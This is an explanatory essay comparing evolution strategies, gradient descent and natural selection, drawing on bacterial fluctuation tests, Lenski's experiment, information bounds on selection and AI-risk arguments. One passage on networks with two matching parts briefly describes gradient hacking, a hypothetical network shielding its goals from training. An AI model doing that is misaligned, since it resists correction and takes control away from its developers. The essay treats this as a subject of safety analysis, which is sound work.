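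The training settings were not matched for the larger models, because Hayes and colleagues used reinforcement-learning models that other groups had published instead of training their own. Developers also have ways to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing a model's answers, such as penalising departures from the original model, so a baseline tuned for variety might do better.

ES does not always preserve variety either. In the EGGROLL experiments, answers became more varied when the reward was Pass@K but less varied when it was for single answers. The choice of reward can therefore matter as much as the search method.

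Developers can also combine the two methods. Ba and colleagues split the same number of updates between ES and GRPO. On the DeepSeek model, ES followed by GRPO scored 52.3% with one attempt, almost as high as GRPO alone, and 79.2% with 32 attempts, slightly higher than ES alone. The same order worked poorly on Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored lower with 32 attempts than either method alone.

### Solutions that tolerate random changes

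Hayes and colleagues suggest that ES preserves variety because it favours weights that still work after random changes. The idea comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). ES reduces the average loss over many randomly changed copies of a network, and if the changes are large enough, the network with the lowest average may differ from the network with the lowest loss of its own.

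Lehman and colleagues first demonstrated this on artificial landscapes with two weights. In one, fitness rises towards the centre but drops to zero in a small hole in the middle. With large noise, ES settled in the hole because most of the copies landed on the high ground around it. In another, fitness rises along a path that steadily narrows. Gradient descent followed the path to the end, but ES with large noise stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides.

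Large noise helped in a third landscape, where a flat gap with zero fitness separates two slopes. Gradient descent stopped at the edge of the gap, while some ES copies landed on the far side and pulled the search across. When Lehman and colleagues removed the high ground beyond the gap, ES stayed where it was. Gradient descent with momentum also crossed the gap, but it moved into the empty region even when there was no high ground on the other side.

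Lehman and colleagues then compared networks that had learned to make a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks with ES, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, the policy-gradient method that Salimans and colleagues had used as a baseline. Each network had about 167,000 weights and scored about 6,000. They added random noise to each network's weights 1,000 times and compared the median score with the original. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

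The genetic algorithm's result is more surprising, because it also relies on random mutations. Its networks were the least robust, even when the added noise was only as large as its training mutations, about a ninth the size of the ES noise. Training by random changes therefore does not guarantee robustness to them. ES directly rewards a high average score among the altered copies, whereas this genetic algorithm needs only a few good children in each generation.

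The test favoured ES because its noise was the same size as the noise used in ES training. Lehman and colleagues left open whether this kind of robustness has practical benefits, such as coping better with new opponents or noisy surroundings.

It is also uncertain whether robustness explains why language models give varied answers. The models that Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned with ES became less tolerant of random changes during training, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But they studied different tasks and did not measure variety, so their results do not rule out the explanation.

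### Networks found by guessing

Fine-tuning results are weak evidence of what each method would produce from scratch. A broader question is why trained networks generalise, or do well on examples they have never seen. A network with far more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways, some of which work badly on new ones. Many researchers have argued that gradient descent steers networks towards the solutions that generalise.

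In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this belief by training networks without gradients. Their simplest method sets all the weights at random and repeats until the network classifies every training example correctly. No guess builds on an earlier one, so the method cannot steer towards a better kind of solution. They also used pattern search, which looks for improvements by trying changes to the weights.

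With few training examples, networks found in these ways were about as accurate on new examples as networks trained by SGD. This suggests that most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, at least in small problems. If so, generalisation comes largely from the structure of the network, and the search method only has to find a setting that fits.

Guessing is limited mainly by the number of guesses it needs. If a random network had an even chance of classifying each example correctly, and the examples were independent, fitting 10 examples would take about 1,000 guesses and fitting 50 would take about a quadrillion. Chiang and colleagues could therefore use guessing only on small training sets, which give even a network trained by gradient descent little to learn from.

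Theory suggests that how much the search method matters depends on the shape of the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the network is a product of weight matrices. It proves that guessing generalises worse as the layers get wider, and that gradient descent can then do better. Guessing generalises better as the number of layers increases. The experiments with small training sets therefore do not justify a general claim that the search method is irrelevant.

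### Evolved pictures and trained copies

Two networks can also give identical outputs while working differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked for such differences in networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a point's position and returns its colour, so running it for every point produces an image. Drawing each hidden unit's output in the same way shows what that unit contributes.

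The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site displayed a set of variations, visitors chose the ones they liked, and a version of the NEAT algorithm mutated the networks that generated them. Other visitors could continue from a published picture. Over many generations, abstract shapes developed into recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

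Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved networks into a standard layered form, then used SGD to train networks with the same layered structure to reproduce the evolved networks' pictures. The outputs looked nearly the same, but the hidden units differed. In the evolved skull network, units tended to represent sensible parts of the picture, and the network encoded the skull's left-right symmetry once and reused it. In the trained copy, the units showed irregular patterns with no clear relation to the parts of a skull.

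Changing individual weights revealed the same contrast. In the evolved network, adjusting one weight could open the skull's mouth or close one eye while leaving most of the picture intact. In the trained copy, similar adjustments distorted the image without producing a meaningful variation. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it represents one feature in several unconnected places, and "entangled", because it mixes unrelated features. They suspect that the same problem limits creativity and continued learning in large models, but their experiment does not test this.

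The comparison is weak evidence about mutation and gradients because several other things differed:

- **Human choice.** People selected the Picbreeder images, and may have preferred pictures whose parts varied in sensible ways. An automatic score would not have had that preference.
- **The target.** Visitors had no final picture in mind, and a skull emerged from a long series of simpler images. SGD had to match the finished skull from the start.
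- **Growth.** NEAT began with small networks and added units gradually. SGD trained the full structure all at once.

The networks are also unusual. Their units use functions such as sine waves and bell curves, which easily produce repetition and symmetry, and each network draws only one picture. Language models have a different structure and must handle a huge variety of inputs. A fairer test of the search methods would evolve networks towards a fixed picture using an automatic score, and train other networks by gradient descent on the series of intermediate images that Picbreeder's visitors chose.

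## What living populations show about blind variation and the pace of selection

Evolutionary algorithms imitate natural selection, but a programmer chooses their scores, population sizes and mutation sizes. Their performance is therefore weak evidence about natural selection, which biologists have to measure in organisms. Experiments on bacteria mostly support the view that mutation is blind, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. How fast selection can improve a population is less settled, and proposed limits on the information gained per generation differ by a factor as large as the population size.

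### Mutations that came before the virus

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, it kills almost all of them, but a few survive and their descendants are resistant. By the 1940s, biologists had two explanations. Either contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant, or resistant mutants were already present and the virus killed the rest. Testing the survivors cannot show which explanation is right, because their descendants are resistant in both cases.

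*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) settled whether a virus causes resistance in bacteria or resistance arises earlier, through random mutation. It compared the number of survivors in many separate cultures. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same tiny chance of surviving, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, following a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If mutations instead occur at random while the cultures grow, the number of survivors depends on when they occur. A mutation at the last division produces one resistant bacterium, but a mutation eight divisions earlier produces 256. Most cultures should then have few survivors or none, and an occasional culture should have hundreds.

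They started each culture with a few hundred bacteria at most, let it grow to hundreds of millions, and spread it on a plate covered with virus. This method is now called the fluctuation test. The table shows the results for 87 cultures.

| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Number of cultures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 to 5 | 12 |
| 6 to 20 | 11 |
| 21 to 100 | 12 |
| 101 to 500 | 6 |

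The average count of resistant bacteria was 28.6 and the variance was 6,431, more than 200 times as large. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of a culture having no resistant bacteria would be less than one in a trillion, yet a third of the cultures had none. The counting method did not cause the variation, because when Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single culture, the average was 16.7 and the variance was 15.

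They also calculated the mutation rate from the share of cultures without survivors. If a third of cultures have no mutations, the average must be about 1.1 mutations per culture, or roughly three per billion cell divisions.

Luria and Delbrück claimed proof only for their own bacteria and virus, and even there the data leave some room for doubt. In *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the two largest experiments and added a third possibility, that some mutations came before the virus and others in response to it. In an experiment with 100 cultures, the data overwhelmingly ruled out the virus as the cause of all the resistance, but purely spontaneous mutation was only two to three times as probable as the mixture. The 87 cultures in the table fitted none of the three models because they had even more jackpots than spontaneous mutation would produce.

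The choice of bacteria was also lucky. About half of bacteria have CRISPR, an immune system that copies pieces of a virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome and uses them to recognise the virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's strain had no working CRISPR system. A working one would have made the results harder to interpret.

### The dispute over directed mutation

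Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, argued that the fluctuation test could not have detected mutations that arise because they are needed, since the virus used in the test kills sensitive bacteria before they can respond. Resistance also appears only several generations after the change in DNA, so a mutation that occurred on contact with the virus would have come too late to save the cell.

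Cairns and colleagues looked for directed mutation under a gentler kind of selection. They took *E. coli* with a defect in the gene for digesting lactose and put them on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria could not grow, but they stayed alive. After two days, each plate had about 20 colonies of mutants that could digest lactose, and about eight more appeared each day. When the researchers added the lactose one or three days late, the colonies were delayed by the same number of days.

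They also checked whether the starving bacteria were simply mutating faster. If so, mutants resistant to valine, a substance unrelated to the test, should have accumulated on the same plates, but they did not. In another case, bacteria without the usual lactose gene could activate a spare one, but this required two separate mutations, each with a frequency below one in 100 million. Colonies still produced the double mutant within about two weeks.

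Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria might choose which mutations to make. In one mechanism they proposed, a cell would make many variants of the RNA that carries a gene's instructions, find the one that produces the best protein, and copy it back into DNA. This would be a form of credit assignment inside a single cell. They acknowledged that "three or four rather ambiguous experiments" could not settle such an important issue.

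Later experiments pointed to simpler explanations. According to *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (2018), two became prominent, and in both, mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful. One is that starvation raises the mutation rate. The other is that some cells carry extra copies of the defective gene. If the gene still works slightly, these cells can grow a little, and each extra copy is another chance for a mutation to repair it.

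*Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) also used the fluctuation test to examine the second explanation, this time in another bacterium. The number of mutants varied widely between cultures, as expected if the first duplications occur during normal growth. Two other methods led to the same conclusion.

The dispute changed what biologists think about mutation rates. *What is mutation?* (2019) argues that cells from bacteria to humans have stress responses that increase mutation, and that this may be the norm. Some of the increase could still be an unavoidable side effect of repairing damaged DNA. *Experimental Design to Evaluate Directed Adaptive Mutation in Mammalian Cells* proposes a way to distinguish a general rise in mutation under stress from a rise specifically in mutations that relieve the stress, and only the specific rise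 would be evidence against blind variation.

Newer versions of the fluctuation test can detect a mixture of causes of mutation, which was not possible with the 1943 data. Husain, Flagg and colleagues (2026), in *A DNA-barcoded Luria-Delbrück assay resolves mechanisms of adaptation*, labelled lineages with short DNA sequences so that they could count very rare events. Disabling a DNA repair system changed the overall number of mutants but not the shape of the distribution. A pulse of ultraviolet light added a separate group of mutants to the spontaneous ones. The method could also show whether a new environment causes some of the mutations that help cells survive it.

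### Fewer mutations in essential genes

A more recent dispute concerns where mutations occur. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported that this small flowering plant has about half as many mutations inside genes as outside them, and even fewer in essential genes. They proposed that chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging protect the important regions. Part of their evidence came from plants bred in conditions that let most mutations survive, to keep selection from removing harmful ones before they were counted.

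The main objection is that many of the reported mutations may be sequencing errors, which are more common in some parts of the genome than in others. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation*, found many such errors in the data, and the main trends disappeared when they used only the higher-quality part.

Monroe and colleagues had also used genetic variation in wild plants, where selection removes harmful mutations. Charlesworth and Jensen (*Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, 2022) showed that selection alone could explain the pattern, even if all regions mutated equally often. Monroe and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2023) on the same day as the sequencing critique. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* (2023), they maintain that their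 findings are genuine despite the errors. Their claim is in serious doubt.

A lower mutation rate in essential genes, if real, would protect genes that mattered in the past. It would not be foresight, because it would not make a helpful mutation in any of them more likely than a harmful one. The table compares this with the other ways mutation rates can vary.

| Departure from a constant rate | Evidence | What it indicates about useful changes |
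|---|---|---|
| Lower rate in essential genes | Disputed | Where changes are usually harmful |
| Higher rate under stress | Strong in bacteria | That the organism is doing badly |
| CRISPR copies DNA from a virus | Well established | Which virus to recognise |

A mutation rate that differs between genes would correspond to a separate step size for each weight in gradient descent, and a rate that rises under stress would correspond to a larger step size when the loss is high, but neither supplies the gradient. CRISPR gives a cell specific information about what to change, but only in response to viruses and similar invaders. CRISPR also had to evolve, which fits Bickhard and Campbell's argument that guidance comes from earlier selection or luck.

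### Lenski's long-term experiment

The most detailed measurements of the pace of selection come from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all started from nearly identical bacteria. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of sugar, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations before the sugar runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later to make evolved bacteria compete directly with their ancestors.

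In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed these competitions over 50,000 generations. The bacteria grew about 1.5 times as fast as their ancestors after 10,000 generations and about 1.7 times as fast after 50,000, so most of the improvement came in the first fifth of the experiment. But the bacteria kept improving, and a curve with no upper limit, fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, correctly predicted the later results.

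This took a very large number of trials, since each population reached about 500 million cells a day and so produced almost four trillion over the 50,000 generations. The figure does not allow a fair comparison with gradient descent, because backpropagation cannot be run on bacteria. The experiment is also more like fine-tuning than pretraining, because the ancestors were already working organisms that only had to adjust to a new routine.

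The pace is slow partly because these bacteria reproduce by dividing, without exchanging genes. If a mutation makes one cell in five million grow 10% faster, that cell's descendants need more than 200 generations to make up half the population. In that time, other useful mutations appear in other cells, and the lineages compete. If one lineage wins, the useful mutations in the others disappear unless they occur again in the winning lineage. Biologists call this clonal interference. Wiser and colleagues reproduced the slowing curve with a model that combined clonal interference with diminishing returns, meaning that a mutation helps less when the organism is already well adapted.

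One population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,000 generations, although citrate had been in every flask from the start. When Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen samples, citrate-eaters appeared again only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations, which suggests that earlier mutations had made the change possible. Selection could not have kept those mutations for the sake of citrate, since they gave no access to it at the time, and gradient descent likewise cannot favor a change for a benefit that comes only later.

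### What sexual recombination adds

Sexual reproduction partly solves the problem of competing mutations, because offspring can inherit useful mutations from both parents. It can also separate a useful mutation from a harmful one. In the first section's two-weight network, the search rejected a mutation that combined a good change to one weight with a bad change to the other. With recombination, some offspring would inherit only the good change.

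Suppose 1,000 organisms each have 10,000 sites in their genome, and each site has a good or a bad version at random. The average organism has 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half reproduce, the parents average about 5,040.

Without recombination or new mutations, offspring are copies of their parents, so the population can't become better than the best organism it started with, which would typically have about 5,160 good versions. With thorough recombination, the offspring of the selected parents have new combinations of versions, and some are better than any organism in the previous generation. Selection can then act again, and the population average passes 5,160 after about five generations and continues to rise.

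Recombination restores the variation that, in Lande's equation, determines how quickly traits respond to selection. It also helps with credit assignment, because selection acts on the same version of a gene in many organisms at once, each with different versions of other genes.

### Three bits per generation

Another way to measure the pace of selection is by how much information it adds to a genome. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, argued for a low limit on this amount. If each pair of parents has 16 offspring and two survive to reproduce, selection has halved the possibilities three times and so supplied three bits of information. Yudkowsky estimated the figure for mammals at about one bit per generation for the whole population, not for each animal.

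Yudkowsky also argued for a limit on how much information selection can maintain against copying errors. On average, each harmful mutation remains in the population until it causes one death or failure to reproduce. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 100 million, so a genome with more than 100 million meaningful bases would accumulate errors faster than selection could remove them. At two bits per base, that limit is 25 megabytes.

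The second calculation failed when Yudkowsky tested it with a simulation of a sexual population. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information increased with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Halving the mutation rate would then quadruple the limit instead of doubling it, and the whole human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay advising readers not to cite the calculation.

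Recombination can break the rule of one death per mutation. With recombination, some offspring inherit many harmful mutations and others inherit few. If selection mostly removes those with many, one death eliminates several mutations.

In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection, that the argument confuses two meanings of information. Selection might make only a limited number of choices, but each choice can interact with random changes and with the rest of the genome, so the number of useful bases could be far larger than the number of bits selection supplied. Yudkowsky accepted part of this. A single mutation can duplicate a whole gene, for example, and so add many meaningful bases at once. But he replied that selection must still protect each of those bases from copying errors.

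### A bound that grows with the population

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a much higher limit on how fast selection can add information. They define the information added by how far selection shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes from what they would be under mutation and chance alone. Selection that determines 100 bases exactly adds 200 bits, while selection that only makes the better version of a gene slightly more common adds a fraction of a bit.

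Their limit depends on how much fitness varies within the population:

cost of selection = average of (relative fitness × log₂ of relative fitness)

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × cost of selection

Relative fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection affects both parents. In Yudkowsky's example, an eighth of the offspring have a relative fitness of 8 and the rest have 0, so the cost is 1/8 × 8 × 3, or three bits. This equals Yudkowsky's figure, but the new limit multiplies it by kN. For a sexual population of 10,000 with a cost of one bit, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation instead of one.

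The factor of N arises because each new generation requires choosing N or 2N parents, and selection influences every choice. If selection is very strong, these choices are mostly redundant. Suppose only one organism has a favoured gene, and selection is so strong that only that organism reproduces. The whole next generation then carries the gene, but the information gained only equals the cost, without the factor of N. When selection is weak and acts on many sites, the choices can together contribute much more information.

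The proof covers mutation, recombination and cases where fitness depends on other organisms. It assumes standard models of reproduction in which the population keeps a constant size and fitness affects an organism's chance of becoming a parent. The result is an upper limit, and real populations may stay far below it. Hledík and colleagues illustrate it with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, which give a maximum rate of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing environments may have reversed earlier gains.

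They did not find a general limit on how much information selection can maintain, but their examples show why the 25-megabyte calculation was too strict. In one simulation, 40 organisms had 1,000 sites under weak selection and recombined freely. Maintaining 88 bits of information took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. For each bit of selection used, this was about 50 times as much information as strong selection would maintain at the same mutation rate. For large populations with frequent mutation, their formula for weak selection also gives the inverse-square relationship that Dai found.

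Populations without recombination did worse at every amount of selection Hledík and colleagues tested. They also cite a proof by Chris Watkins that such populations can maintain only about ln(N)/μ bits, where μ is the mutation rate, however much selection they undergo. Limits close to the older ones may therefore apply to asexual organisms.

### Bits per episode and bits per token

A similar calculation applies to training neural networks. If an episode of reinforcement learning ends in a pass or a fail, the result provides at most one bit of information, and it provides the full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If the network succeeds 1% of the time, an episode provides about 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always a fail.

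Text provides much more information, because a language model predicts every token. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more information that token provides. The 770-million-weight model that Ma and colleagues trained with AdamW finished with a loss equivalent to about 4.1 bits per token, so even then a 1,000-token passage contained about 4,100 bits that the model had not predicted. Much of this is detail that no model could predict or would need to remember, so the figure is an upper limit on what the model could learn from the passage.

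This difference comes from the task, not the gradient. Like ES, a policy-gradient method with a pass-or-fail reward gets at most one bit per episode from the reward. The gradient affects how much of the available information a method can use. In Sarkar and colleagues' EGG experiments, each mirrored pair of copies supplied at most one bit, though each copy had read 100 bytes of text. Backpropagation uses the error at every token.

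Natural selection is closer to the pass-or-fail case. An animal takes in a huge amount of information during its life, but selection acts only through the number of offspring it leaves. Hledík and colleagues' bound shows that a large population can still gain many bits per generation, because many animals live and reproduce at once.

### The size of the genome

The information that selection accumulates must also fit into the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. It probably holds far less, because many bases could change without much effect. Hledík and colleagues estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, although weak selection could spread more information over the rest.

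A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, or about 30,000 for every base in the genome, so the genome is too small to specify the strength of each one. Genes instead control how cells divide, move and connect, and experience then adjusts the connections. Those adjustments are not copied into the genome, so children do not inherit what their parents learned.

Neural networks have no such bottleneck between training and the finished weights, which matters to the dispute over whether training resembles evolution. At two bytes per weight, a network with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times the maximum capacity of the human genome. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly, whereas a mutation can change the brain's connections only by changing how the brain grows or learns.

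## Arguments over whether gradient training differs in kind from natural selection

Gradient descent differs from natural selection in more than its use of gradients. A developer chooses the score that training optimizes, training changes weights instead of a genome, and the finished network keeps what it learned. Writers on AI disagree about which differences matter, mainly because some treat human evolution as a guide to the future of AI and others think the comparison is misleading.

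Evolution strategies (ES) can be used to test these arguments because they can train the same networks as gradient descent, towards the same scores, without backpropagation. If ES and gradient descent share a feature that natural selection lacks, the gradient cannot explain that difference.

### Blind adjustment and a wider bottleneck

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that developers cannot rely on gradient descent to give an AI the goals they intend. In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but they consider the two very different because gradient descent takes in far more information. "Blindly" must mean without foresight or understanding, since they explain that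 gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the result.

The best-known argument from the similarity between gradient training and natural selection uses humans as its example. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people use contraception, and few make reproduction their main goal. A process that rewards outward behaviour can therefore produce a system whose goals differ from what the process selected for. The argument does not depend on how the process finds improvements, so the use of a gradient does not refute it. But a single example shows only that such a mismatch can happen, not how likely it is under a different process.

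*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, is largely about the differences between gradient training and natural selection. The pessimist accepts that the two processes differ but denies that the differences affect the conclusion. The optimist replies that developers can specify the output they want for billions of inputs, which restricts the possible results far more than selection for reproductive success does.

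Yudkowsky and Soares also use this difference to argue that training an AI in a copy of the early human environment would probably not make it honest or friendly. Our ancestors benefited from seeming trustworthy, but a small genome had no room for complete instructions on when to lie. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simpler solution. A network with billions of weights has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so gradient descent has less need for the simpler solution.

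The claim about information is plausible but overstated. Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection in early humans could add only a handful of bits per generation, whereas Hledík and colleagues' upper limit allows 600 in their example of a population of 10,000. Even so, a thousand generations at that rate would add only 75 kilobytes. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 770 million weights. At its final loss, a thousand batches of a million tokens each would contain about 500 megabytes of information that the model had not predicted. Much of that would be useless detail, but the gap is still very wide.

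The argument about friendliness depends more on the size of the genome than on the gradient. A network has as much room for separate patterns under ES as under gradient descent, though ES would fill it far more slowly. A preference for simple solutions may not come from the search method either. In Chiang and colleagues' experiments with small training sets, networks found by guessing did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

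Yudkowsky and Soares also use the difference to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them, though they call the explanation a wild guess. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each doing about four operations in sequence, so it can do only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. Training could fill it with a vast number of patterns, but each had to fit within those steps. Yudkowsky and Soares add that models already seemed less shallow by August 2025. A model can get past the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning.

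This limit comes from the network's design, so it would apply to ES too. Using gradients may still encourage such designs, because backpropagation has to retrace every step of a computation, while selection depends only on the final result. In the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, the commenter 1a3orn similarly argues that a mutation can succeed even if it leads to ten million sequential steps of computation, as long as the extra energy use does the organism little harm.

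### Two parts that have to match

*Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (leogao, 2021) makes a stronger claim about the gradient itself. Suppose a network has two identical parts and a final step that compares their outputs. The network works normally if the outputs match, but its output is useless if they differ. A random mutation almost never changes both parts in the same way, so selection rejects nearly every change to them, whereas gradient descent changes both together.

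The example is relevant to gradient hacking, the possibility that a network could arrange its weights so that training cannot change its goals. Duplicate parts might protect those goals from mutation, but not from gradient descent.

A version with two weights, a and b, shows how this works:

loss = (3 − average of a and b)² + 1,000 × (a − b)²

If both weights are 1, the loss is 4 and both slopes are −2. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises both weights to 1.1 and reduces the loss to 3.61. A mutation that raises a by 0.1 and leaves the other weight unchanged increases the loss to 13.8. If mutations to each weight have a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 4% of them reduce the loss. With many weights in each part, useful mutations would be far rarer.

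Commenters objected that gradient descent would struggle too, because the two parts are never exactly equal in practice. In the two-weight version, a step size of 0.05 multiplies the size of any difference between a and b by 199 at each step, so even a rounding error soon ruins the result. Gradient descent is stable only with a step size below 0.0005. Near that limit, halving the distance to the best solution takes about 1,400 steps instead of 14.

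Smaller mutations are also more likely to reduce the loss. With a standard deviation of 0.0005, about 38% of them do. This fits the earlier proofs that selection follows the gradient on average when mutations are tiny. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) extends that result to a simple genetic algorithm.

The thought experiment therefore shows a sharp difference only when mutations are large compared with the mismatch that the network can tolerate. Mutations may often be that large in organisms, because a DNA base either changes or stays the same, and some single changes have large effects. This is less true of evolutionary search on neural networks, where a programmer can make mutations as small as needed. Even with small mutations, gradient descent still differs from selection because it calculates the right joint change in advance, while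 selection can act on that change only after mutation produces it.

### Evolution as the search for a learning algorithm

Comparing gradient descent with natural selection may also match up the wrong stages. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people make the comparison. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure, its starting state and the rules by which it learns. Gradient descent is itself a learning rule that developers apply to a structure people designed.

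Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, had already developed this objection. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of subjects as people can. Byrnes argued that AGI would resemble a product of evolution only if three conditions all held:

- An automated search finds the algorithm that does the thinking.
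- The search does most of the design work, so people do not understand how the result operates.
- The result can think and learn without the search continuing to run, as people can without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes expected at least one of them to fail. Automated search suits algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as one for recognising trucks in photographs. By contrast, a single run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, but the principles behind such algorithms are fairly simple, and people invented all the well-known ones. Byrnes therefore compared the genome to the code that a programmer writes, and learning during a lifetime to training.

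The genome is far too small to specify the strength of each connection in the brain, which supports this view. In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares, like some evolutionary psychologists, give learning during a lifetime a smaller role, and that this explains part of their disagreement.

Gradient descent has already produced something like a learning algorithm, which is the weak point of this argument. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 does this, but did not expect it to be enough for AGI.

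In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman argues that gradient descent is analogous to evolution, and in-context learning to human learning. Gradient descent is slow, needs far more text than any person reads, and can erase old skills while adding new ones. People learn quickly from an explanation or a few examples, much as a language model does from its prompt. On this view, pretraining corresponds to the billions of years of evolution before a person's birth.

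| In humans | Counterpart for Byrnes | Counterpart for Buckman |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | People designing the learning algorithm | Gradient descent |
| Genome | The program's code | The trained weights |
| Learning during a lifetime | Gradient descent | Learning from the prompt |
| An adult | The trained network | The network after reading the prompt |

Buckman notes, as a difficulty for this mapping, that large language models have more weights than the human genome has bases and start each conversation with abilities far beyond a newborn's. Hoy and colleagues' experiments also weaken the point about lost skills. GRPO, which uses gradients, preserved earlier skills better than ES did, so forgetting depends on the method and its settings.

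Byrnes's mapping fits the kind of change involved, since gradient descent and the brain both adjust individual connections. Buckman's fits the order of events, in which a long, resource-intensive process produces a system that then learns quickly. Buckman also describes backpropagation as a far more efficient way to calculate the change that selection would make on average. On this view, gradient training differs from natural selection only in degree.

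Charlie Steiner, another respondent to CuriousApe11, pointed out that evolution may become a better comparison if developers use more meta-learning, in which a system is trained to learn.

### What animals lose at death

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses the same two levels of learning to argue against the "sharp left turn", Soares's forecast that AI abilities may suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept AI safe stop working. Supporters of this forecast often point to humans, who went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with roughly the same brains.

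Pope traces that leap to a peculiar kind of waste:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, through billions of small changes to their brains.
2. When they die, what they learned disappears. Only slight changes in the genome carry over to the next generation.
3. Humans developed culture, which passes on part of what each generation learns.

If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Pope supposes that only a ten-thousandth of what people learn enters culture. If each brain update achieves at least as much as one generation of natural selection, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

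The exact ratio is unreliable because it compares numbers of updates instead of amounts of information. If a generation of selection added 600 bits and a brain update added one, the ratio would fall to about 200, which would still be a large acceleration.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computation into one large run and keep the weights. They do not train millions of small networks, delete them and keep only a slight improvement in the design. Although they start each new model from scratch, each one uses far more computation than the last, so reusing the earlier work would not produce a similar leap.

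Like the argument about friendliness, this one does not depend on the gradient, because a developer who trained a network by ES would also keep its weights. The important difference is that natural selection discards most of what individuals learn, however their brains learn it.

Critics point out that many animals already pass on something besides genes, as when the young imitate their parents or beavers inherit a dam. If such channels were so valuable, critics find it odd that evolution left a huge gain unused until humans appeared. Culture may instead have started a new evolutionary process, in which ideas compete and spread between brains. One reply is that imitation and dams carry far less information than speech, and that animals rarely improve on what they inherit. Pope's explanation remains plausible, but the history is too uncertain to establish it.

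### Which differences come from the gradient

Whether gradient training differs in kind from natural selection depends on the criterion. The table includes evolution strategies (ES) so that readers can separate the effects of the gradient from the effects of training a network.

| Criterion | Natural selection | ES | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction known before testing a change | No | No | Yes, for small steps |
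| Foresight over many steps | No | No | No |
| Information from each trial | Number of offspring | One score | A slope for every weight |
| What changes | Genome | Weights | Weights |
| Who sets the objective | Nobody | Developer | Developer |

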